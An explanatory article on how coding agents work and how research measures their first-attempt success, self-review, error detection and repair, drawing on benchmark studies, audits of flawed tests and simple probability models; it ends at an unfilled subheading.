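# Coding agents' first-attempt success and their ability to find and fix their own mistakes

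## How a coding agent works and what counts as a first attempt

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a software project and decides when the work is finished. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. A developer types a request, such as a bug report or a description of a new feature, and the agent returns a finished change with a short message about what it did.

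How far the developer can rely on that change depends on how good the agent is at getting it right at the first attempt and at noticing and fixing its mistakes. As of late 2026, agents are much better at the first than the second. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that agents completed 95% of requests on average when each request came on its own. Models that were shown a finished implementation and asked whether it was correct gave the right answer 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Interpreting such figures requires knowing what counts as an attempt and how much the agent learned about its own result along the way.

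### The model, the harness and the loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command itself. Separate software called the harness (also called a "scaffold" or "framework") gives the model its tools, carries out its commands, passes back the results and manages the session.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a final message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a final message. The cycle has no built-in check that the work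 is right, and the same model that does the work also determines when it is done.

A small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, illustrates the loop. Django's floatformat function, which formats numbers for display, was dropping digits from numbers in Python's exact Decimal type. The correct fix was one line long. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares the trajectories of two agents on this bug. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, commands, edits and results. The agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, ran several rounds of checks and submitted a correct fix after 37 actions. The agent built on the older GPT-4 also found the right file, but it edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed after 36 actions.

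Both agents used the same harness, so the difference came from the model. The model generally seems to matter more than the harness. Across 9,374 trajectories, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with the same model agreed on far more tasks than agents with the same harness, and that the gap between harnesses shrank as models improved. A score still reflects both, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the evaluation of an agent as a test of harness and model together.

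### Hidden tests and self-tests

A repository contains a project's code and the history of its changes. Users report bugs and ask for features in issues. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Many pull requests include tests, which are short programs that call the code and check the result.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into *SWE-bench*, a benchmark for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and selected those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying the developers' fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model gets the issue and the unfixed repository and must produce the edit.

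A fix succeeds if it passes two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once a correct fix is in, so they check the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and check that existing behaviour still works; SWE-bench runs a median of 51 additional tests per task for this purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the algebra library SymPy. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the fail-to-pass test calls kernS on that expression and compares the result with the right one. A fix that stops the crash but breaks something that used to work has caused a regression and fails.

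Benchmarks keep these deciding tests, called hidden tests, from the agent. Self-tests are the checks that the agent writes or chooses to run before handing in its work, like the rounds of checking in the successful Django run. A self-test can pass on wrong code if both are based on the same misreading of the task. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that floatformat only needs to preserve ten digits, write code that preserves ten, and try it on a ten-digit number. The self-test would pass, but a hidden test with a twenty-digit number would fail. Cuadron and Gupta call a change that an agent hands in as finished, but that fails its hidden tests, a silent miss.

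Hidden tests are an imperfect measure of correctness. Some are too strict. One SWE-bench task concerns a setting that the library scikit-learn ignored, and its hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. Developers working with OpenAI screened 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% of them because their tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI then released a cleaner set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, but has since stopped reporting scores on it because, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflect how much a model was exposed to the benchmark during training. Other tests are too lenient. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites studies in which changes that passed the benchmark's tests failed the developers' broader tests.

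So a flawed test can occasionally cause a silent miss. Researchers building newer benchmarks work to rule this out. Cuadron and Gupta had models from three families compare every task description with its hidden tests, and rewrote the description until all three accepted it. For *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) read trial runs by several models and discarded seven of 100 candidate tasks as defective.

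### Counting attempts: pass@1 and pass@k

The same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so researchers often run each task several times. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. With k = 1 it is simply the success rate of a single attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimate. Make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, count the c attempts that pass the tests, and compute

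pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, eight being the number that Cuadron and Gupta ran. Six of the eight fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them include only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives only 0.68, because it can count the same failed attempt more than once. Chen and colleagues showed that this formula is biased.

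The rise from 25% to 79% with three more attempts is useful only if somebody knows which of the four attempts is right. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an "oracle", which already knows the tests, pick the best sample. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each, and 77.5% with 100 samples per problem and the tests to choose among them. When the researchers instead chose, from the same number of samples, the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, a gain about a sixth as large.

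An agent that could reliably tell its good attempts from its bad ones could turn a high pass@k into a high pass@1 without help, by retrying until it had a good one. For a developer who receives one change and has no hidden tests, pass@1 is the measure that matters. For work that has to succeed every time, Anthropic recommends a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times out of three about 42% of the time.

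### One attempt, two meanings

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an attempt was one output. The model read the description of a function and wrote the function without running or revising it. The researchers treated repeated sampling as a rough substitute for how people program, which involves trying several approaches and fixing bugs before something works.

One attempt is one submission, but a coding agent can run its code, see it fail and revise it many times before submitting. Cuadron and Gupta gave their agents sequences of 20 requests, and the median sequence took between 182 and 739 model calls, depending on the model. That is roughly 9 to 37 calls per request, all within a single attempt.

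One-shot success for an agent means that the first change it submits passes the hidden tests, without any outside feedback. The score includes some self-correction, because an agent that writes a faulty line, finds it in its own testing and fixes it gets the same credit as one that never wrote the faulty line. It is hard to say how much this self-correction contributes. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that put more effort into validation succeeded more often. This is consistent with the idea that checking helps, but a stronger model may simply do more checking and also write better code.

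Measuring how well agents notice mistakes is complicated because the mistakes in a submitted change are the ones that got past the agent's own checks. In an experiment that starts from submissions, the agent has to find mistakes it has already missed once, so its detection rate will probably be lower than if the researchers had also counted the errors it caught while working. An agent with a low rate may still catch many mistakes before it submits, though the ones it misses are what matter to the person receiving the change.

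### How much the agent learns about its own result

Experiments differ mainly in how much the agent is told after it submits its work. The invented messages below show four levels of help after a failed floatformat fix.

| Degree of help | What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Told nothing | The next request | Think of checking the earlier work, find the mistake, fix it |
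| Asked to review | "Check whether the floatformat change is correct." | Judge whether there is a mistake, find it, fix it |
| Told that something failed | "Verification failed." | Find the mistake, fix it |
| Told what failed | The name of the failing test | Trace the failure to its cause, fix it |

Cuadron and Gupta's experiments include all four, although in their review setting a model only accepts or rejects a finished implementation, without knowing who wrote it. Wang and colleagues sort delegation on a similar scale, from a user who explains how to fix a failure to one who never mentions it.

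Asking an agent to review its code is very different from sending it a failure message. A review request can come whether the code is right or wrong, so the agent has to decide which it is, and it can break correct code by trying to fix it. A failure message comes only when the code has failed, so the sender has already made the hardest judgement, which is that something is wrong. Early research on self-correction often did not distinguish between the two.

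### Early findings, 2023 and 2024

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could improve their answers by reviewing them, as many hoped at the time. The questions did not involve code. The researchers had GPT-4 solve 200 grade-school maths problems, review its answers and answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The weaker GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where the wrong options often looked plausible enough to switch to. When the researchers used the known solutions to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this help, which isn't available outside a benchmark.

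In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) split self-correction into finding a mistake and correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first error in each faulty one. GPT-4, the best model they tried, gave the right location 52.87% of the time, although annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about the mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave another model, PaLM 2, the location of its own error and had it redo the solution from that step. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the puzzle. Some of this improvement came from simply trying again, since restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%. The procedure also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, though the samples were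 rather small.

Tyen and colleagues calculated how this trade-off changes with a model's starting accuracy. On one of the puzzles, the procedure would raise a model with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. These percentages come from models that are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies, and it is least favorable when first attempts are already good.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone, and listed code generation among the tasks with negative results. Several positive findings had depended on access to the correct answers, or on a weak first prompt that left easy improvements for the review. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than solving, such as combining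 four given numbers to make 24. Models could also improve their answers with reliable external feedback or large-scale training for self-correction. The bottleneck was producing the feedback, and this was still difficult in mathematics in 2025, when *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reported that models had trouble locating errors in a solution even when given the reference solution.

Coding agents are hard to place in the survey's categories. Kamoi and colleagues count a code interpreter as a source of external information, and an agent has one available throughout its run. An interpreter is very good at exposing crashes, but it doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood the request, because running a program shows only what it does, and the agent has to rely on its own understanding of what the program should do.

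## The arithmetic of first attempts, detection and repair

An agent that reviews its own finished change may fix a mistake or mistakenly alter code that was already right. If nobody tells the agent whether the change is correct, five probabilities determine which effect is larger. The last column gives invented values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | One-shot success: the change was right before the review | 0.6 or 0.95 |
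| d | Detection rate: the agent notices a mistake that is there | 0.2 |
| r | Repair rate: the agent fixes a mistake it has noticed | 0.7 |
| f | False alarm: the agent sees a mistake in right code | 0.1 |
| b | Acting on a false alarm breaks the code | 0.2 |

A change can end up right in two ways. It can start right and stay right, which happens unless a false alarm leads the agent to break it. Or it can start wrong, and the agent notices the mistake and fixes it. Adding the two gives

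chance of being right after one review = p(1 − f·b) + (1 − p)·d·r

The review helps only if (1 − p)·d·r is larger than p·f·b. The product d·r is the fix rate per round, α, and f·b is the damage rate, β. In the example, α is 0.14 and β is 0.02, so the agent is seven times as likely to fix a wrong change as to break a right one.

This review helps the weaker agent but hurts the stronger one. Out of 1,000 changes with p = 0.6, 400 are wrong. The agent notices 80 of them and fixes 56. It also raises false alarms on 60 of the 600 right changes and breaks 12, so the share of right changes rises from 0.6 to 0.644. With p = 0.95, only 50 changes are wrong. The agent notices 10 and fixes 7, but it raises 95 false alarms and breaks 19 right changes, so the share falls to 0.938. Both agents review equally well, but the stronger one has far fewer mistakes to find. Its warnings are also less useful to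 a developer, since only 10 of its 105 alarms point to a real mistake, compared with 80 of 140 for the weaker agent.

The formula also shows which improvements would help most. At p = 0.6, perfect repair (r = 1) would raise the result only from 0.644 to 0.668, because the agent can't fix the 320 mistakes it never noticed. Raising detection to 0.8 and leaving repair at 0.7 would give 0.812. At p = 0.95, even perfect repair would leave the agent at 0.941, worse than if it had skipped the review. Raising detection to 0.8 instead would give 0.959, and never breaking correct code would do nearly as well, at 0.957.

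### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to language models' answers to questions, with α and β in place of the four finer probabilities. They split self-correction into a "confidence level", the chance that a right answer stays right (1 − β), and a "critique score", the chance that a wrong answer becomes right (α). They measured both by asking eleven models each question a second time.

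On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of the small model Llama3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while that of the stronger GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers, but it had few wrong ones to fix and fixed only 23.9% of them, against 44.9% for Llama3-8B. A model that starts with high accuracy can still improve. Qwen2.5-72B kept 99.9% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose from 95.7% to 95.9%. All of these models are old, and the percentages here only illustrate the formula.

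Prompting a model to look for errors can help it find more real mistakes, but it can also make it wrongly flag correct answers. Yang and colleagues tried such a prompt with Llama3-8B. Averaged over three sets of questions, the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that stressed confidence had the opposite effect.

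The critique score α combines noticing mistakes with fixing them, but the difference matters for coding agents. An agent with d = 0.2 and r = 0.7 has the same α as one with d = 0.7 and r = 0.2, so the two do equally well when they review their work alone. If a user reports every failure, detection no longer matters, and the first agent fixes 70% of its mistakes while the second fixes 20%. Real coding agents look more like the first. *FeatureArc* found that agents noticed an earlier error in only about 5% of cases, but repaired it in 34 of the 50 cases where they noticed it.

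### Reviewing again and again

An agent can also review its work repeatedly, starting each time from whatever the last round left. If α and β stay the same, the code moves between two states, right and wrong, with fixed probabilities. This is a two-state Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. The share of right code settles at the level s where breakages and fixes balance, so that s·β = (1 − s)·α. Solving for s gives

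long-run share of right code = α / (α + β)

In the example this is 0.14/0.16, or 0.875. Each round closes 16% (α + β) of the remaining distance.

| Starting point | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| 0.95 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.875 |

The long-run share doesn't depend on the starting point, so enough rounds of review would make the two agents equally good. That share is also the break-even point for a single round, so review helps an agent that starts below it and harms one that starts above it. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for skipping review on questions that a model will probably get right first time. Even when the share has settled at 0.875, each round still breaks about 17 or 18 changes in every 1,000 and fixes as many others, so what the developer receives depends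 partly on when the agent stops.

The model fits some data well. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same limit and tested it on eight language models and eight sets of questions, including short programming problems. Their predictions from one measured round closely matched the results over five rounds. When they added a perfect verifier, which stops right answers from being changed to wrong ones and so sets β to zero, accuracy rose towards 100%.

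*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) concludes from the same chain that no single round has to be reliable, because any chance of improvement still pulls the answers towards the long-run share. How encouraging this is depends on that share, which exceeds one half only if α is larger than β. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) found that two small models often damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones.

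### Tasks that differ and rounds that repeat

The weakest assumption in the chain is that all wrong changes are equally easy to fix. Suppose 40 changes out of 100 are wrong, and the agent fixes 14% of the remaining wrong changes each round and never breaks anything. After ten rounds, about nine are still wrong. Now suppose it fixes 28% of one half per round and can't fix the other half. The fix rate in the first round is still 14%, but after ten rounds about 21 changes are still wrong. A fix rate measured in one round can therefore make further rounds look much more useful than they are.

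Real programming tasks seem closer to the second case. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, followed three models as they revised faulty programs in response to feedback. The models were 36 times as likely to fix a faulty program when another first attempt at the same task had passed as when every first attempt had failed. More than half of the total improvement came in the first revision.

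The rounds aren't independent either. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model saw only its latest answer, so earlier rounds couldn't influence it. But a coding agent usually continues in the same session, with its earlier reasoning in view, and whatever led it to overlook a mistake the first time is likely still there the second time. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, about 38% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program ten times in a row, and about 49% did when the model could see its full history. Wang-Lin and colleagues saw a model add a change, remove it and add it again without end.

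### From one request to twenty

Most development work consists of many requests, each building on the code left by the last. If an agent succeeds at each request with probability p, and each result is independent of the others, it gets all n requests right with probability pⁿ. For twenty requests, that probability is 36% when p = 0.95 and 82% when p = 0.99. Even small changes in p matter a lot. The review that lowered the stronger agent's p from 0.95 to 0.938 would reduce its chance of getting all twenty right from 36% to 28%.

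If successes aren't independent, an agent may complete more or fewer sequences than independence would predict. For example, an agent that always succeeds in 95% of projects and always fails in the rest still has a success rate of 0.95 per request, but it completes 95% of its sequences. Something like this may happen in *APIFlow-Bench*, a benchmark from Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) in which agents work through long chains of dependent calls to web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which would predict a pass rate of about 35% for chains of twenty if successes were independent, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from grading, since a chain could pass without every intermediate step being checked. But Wan and colleagues also think that success is correlated within a session, because a model that does well in the early part of a chain tends to do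 well in the rest.

Unnoticed mistakes have the opposite effect, because later work depends on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. In its invented example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers from contamination, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from noticing and repairing errors before the run fails.

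### The constant-hazard account

The same reasoning can apply to the length of a task. The research organisation METR gave agents 170 tasks, many of them in software, and recorded how long each one took a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple rule fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. The agent has a constant chance of failing, called a hazard, during each minute of work that a human would need. If h is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

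success(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes, and would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

If a task is a string of independent subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task, the hazard should be constant. Ord took the good fit of this model as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success declined more slowly on long tasks, possibly because people go back and correct their mistakes.

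The account assumes that an agent still working is no more likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first, but unnoticed errors can raise that risk. An agent that misreads a function in the fifth minute and carries on is more likely to fail in the fiftieth than one that read it correctly. Errors can also lead to more errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total, and earlier mistakes in the history made later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and reports that asking models to verify their own work did not fully remove the effect, but letting them reason at length before answering did. For a coding agent, such reasoning would solve only part of the problem, since the faulty code would still be in the repository.

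Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change over time, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and declines over time when k is lower. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for recent models, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He also warned that the task length at which agents reach 99% success is very uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

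But a declining curve doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard ones lower the average success rate quickly at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it up at long lengths. The average then flattens even if the hazard is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR-style curves can't rule out even a hazard that rises during a task. Zhao also had two models do the same opening steps in shorter and longer versions of a task. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those steps in the longer version, largely because the prompt contained longer lists. The difficulty of a step therefore depends on the task around it, and both pⁿ and the half-life are better used as baselines than as forecasts.

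### Is checking easier than writing?

The detection rate has a large effect in nearly all of these calculations, and there is a good argument that it should be high. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take a long time to fill in but is trivial to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the more abstract reason that a writer has to find a chain of valid steps among many possible ones, while a checker only has to test the chain it is given. A coding agent can also run its code to check it.

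Checking a program is harder than checking a sudoku grid. A finished grid can be checked completely against a few fixed rules, but a program has to behave correctly on every input, and a test tries only some of them. An agent that writes its own tests also has to work out the expected results from the request, whereas the rules of sudoku are known in advance.

If an agent misreads the request, its tests can pass on wrong code, as in the floatformat example. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, call this a common-mode failure, in which two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. More rounds of testing don't help, because d is close to zero in every round for this kind of mistake. The false-alarm rate can also rise, since a test based on a misreading may reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta found that test suites written by four models often failed the correct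 human implementation.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much existing code influences the tests that models write for it. They collected faulty programs written by five models, leaving out those that crashed or failed most of the reference tests, and had the models write new tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description before any code existed caught 25%. Both figures are low, partly because the researchers deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to expose. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that writes tests as it goes. In most of the agent's failures, the code passed the tests the agent had written but failed the hidden ones.

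Even an agent that interprets the task correctly can leave part of it untested. In an experiment by Sion and April, the agent's programs were correct, but its tests missed many of the 46 faults that the researchers then planted in three small services. A verifier that started in a fresh session, without the builder's conversation or tests, caught more of the faults, but a few of its tests were wrong. Using a model from a different company as the verifier did not improve the results further.

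## Single tasks: what agents hand in as finished

An agent's one-shot success depends heavily on how long the task is and how clear its description is. Cuadron and Gupta reported a 95% average on single requests whose descriptions they had checked against the hidden tests. On longer tasks, even the best agents of late 2026 fail more often, and a failed change usually looks as finished as a correct one.

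### First-attempt success in late 2026

METR, whose data Ord and Hamilton analysed, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

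A model with a 27-hour horizon can be expected to succeed 80% of the time only on much shorter tasks. If the curves Hamilton fitted to earlier models also hold for newer ones, the limit would be between four and eight hours.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. METR bases the length of a task on the average time of the people who completed it, and treats that time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found that allowing for errors in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for a model hardly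 rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase in horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the startup Datacurve, is closer to ordinary development. The research group Epoch AI describes it as 113 long tasks in 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. Its creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. They also wrote each task's checks by hand, to test what the program does rather than how the agent built it. When Datacurve released the benchmark in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model, according to VentureBeat. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 74.3% over five trials of version 1.1, according to Anthropic's system card,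 as cited by LLM Reference. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much models improved, because the benchmark version and the setup also changed. At either score, a leading agent still gets more than a quarter of these tasks wrong at the first attempt.

All of these figures come from work that a program can check. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

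### Broken tests and miscounted mistakes

OpenAI audited two leading coding benchmarks for flawed tasks and withdrew its support for both of them in 2026.

The first was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI took the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One task is to change pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, so that it reads type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before any checks run.

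These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the flawed tasks could account for most of the remaining failures. But models did pass some tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

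OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers per task reviewed the same set and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

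Some of these tasks reject correct work because the tests are too strict or the description is incomplete or misleading. Others accept incomplete work because the tests check too little. The engineers saw too little checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice as many as the agents did. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so a pass on this benchmark doesn't guarantee a correct change.

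Flawed tests distort the count of mistakes most when agents are usually right. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 3% of correct changes. Out of 1,000 changes from an agent that is right 60% of the time, 400 are real mistakes and 18 are false ones. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, there are 50 real mistakes and about 28 false ones, so more than a third of its apparent mistakes are correct changes. If the agent reviews one of these correct changes and rightly concludes that it is fine, the researchers will record that it missed a mistake. Tests that reject correct changes therefore make the detection rate look lower than it is, while tests that are too lenient leave real mistakes out of the count.

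### The same mistake on every run

Comparing agents' submissions with the test results shows how often they hand in incorrect work as finished. In *Confident and Wrong*, Aman Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their success rates are well below those of current models.

| Model | Runs submitted | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks submitted all five times and never passed |
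|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted something every time and was wrong more than half the time. Gemini submitted least often but passed more tests than GPT-5. In all five runs of one task, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit. This kind of failure wastes steps, but the user can see that there is no result.

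GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It failed 19 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, whereas it would have failed about three that way if every run had had an independent 44% chance of success. One of the 19 concerns the astronomy library Astropy, which silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The fix was to delete the four lines that did the conversion. Claude misread the task as a request to keep the conversion and warn users that it would be removed, and spent 30 to 50 steps per run on the warning. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way but took only seven steps. Both models submitted a solution in all five runs, and none of the solutions was correct.

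When people doubt a model's answer, they often ask again and see whether the answers agree. This works if errors are random, because wrong answers will then tend to differ from each other, but not if the model misreads the request in the same way each time. GPT-5's five patches (the edits it submitted) for a task were about as similar when all five were wrong as they were in general. The average text overlap between patches for the same task was 0.27 when GPT-5 always failed the task and 0.29 over all 50 tasks, apparently on the same measure. Patches from different tasks scored 0.01, but comparing against that figure exaggerates the similarity, since any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same lines.

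Repeated runs also helped less than the single-run success rate would suggest. When the hidden tests were used to pick a correct patch from three runs, GPT-5's success rate rose from 44% to 58%. It would have risen to 82% if each run's success had been independent of the others.

The OpenAI audit suggests another explanation for some of these failures. A test that requires an unstated function name will reject every reasonable patch on every run, and the patches may well look alike. All four models failed eight of the 50 tasks on every run, as one would expect if the tests were broken. But even without those eight, GPT-5 failed all five submissions on 11 of the remaining 42 tasks, and its success rate would rise only to 53%. At least one other model passed each of the 11, so their tests can be passed, though a model might have passed a flawed one from memory. OpenAI found that Claude Opus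 4.5 could recall the fix for the Astropy bug almost word for word.

Newer models show a similar pattern, but with more tasks solved only some of the time. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on software with a visual interface. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made three fresh attempts at each of 29 game-development tasks. It solved 10 every time, 11 never and 8 some of the time. Its first-attempt success rate was 37.9%. If every attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, it would have solved only one or two tasks every time and about seven never. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved just one task on all three attempts.

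A retry can still be worthwhile when somebody knows the first attempt failed. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) reports that 60% of 449 first attempts at fixing real Python bugs passed. When the agent retried its failures with no record of the earlier attempt, 29.8% passed, about half the first-attempt rate, presumably because the failures were concentrated on harder bugs.

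### Defects that surface months later

Hidden tests mostly check what somebody asked for, so a change can pass all of them and still cause a problem nobody anticipated. For example, a contributor changed pytest, a tool for running tests, to recognise virtual environments (the folders where developers install a project's packages) by looking for Python's standard marker file. The change passed its tests and a review, and the maintainers merged it. But environments created with conda, a widely used package manager, didn't contain that file, so pytest began collecting tests from the packages installed in them. Users reported the problem within 23 days, and a second pull request fixed it.

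*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight-SWE, a benchmark built from 212 such pairs of pull requests. The agent receives the code as it was before the first pull request and a description of that task, but no information about the later defect. The researchers then run the tests from both pull requests to see whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided the defect that the human developer introduced.

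#### Finding the pairs

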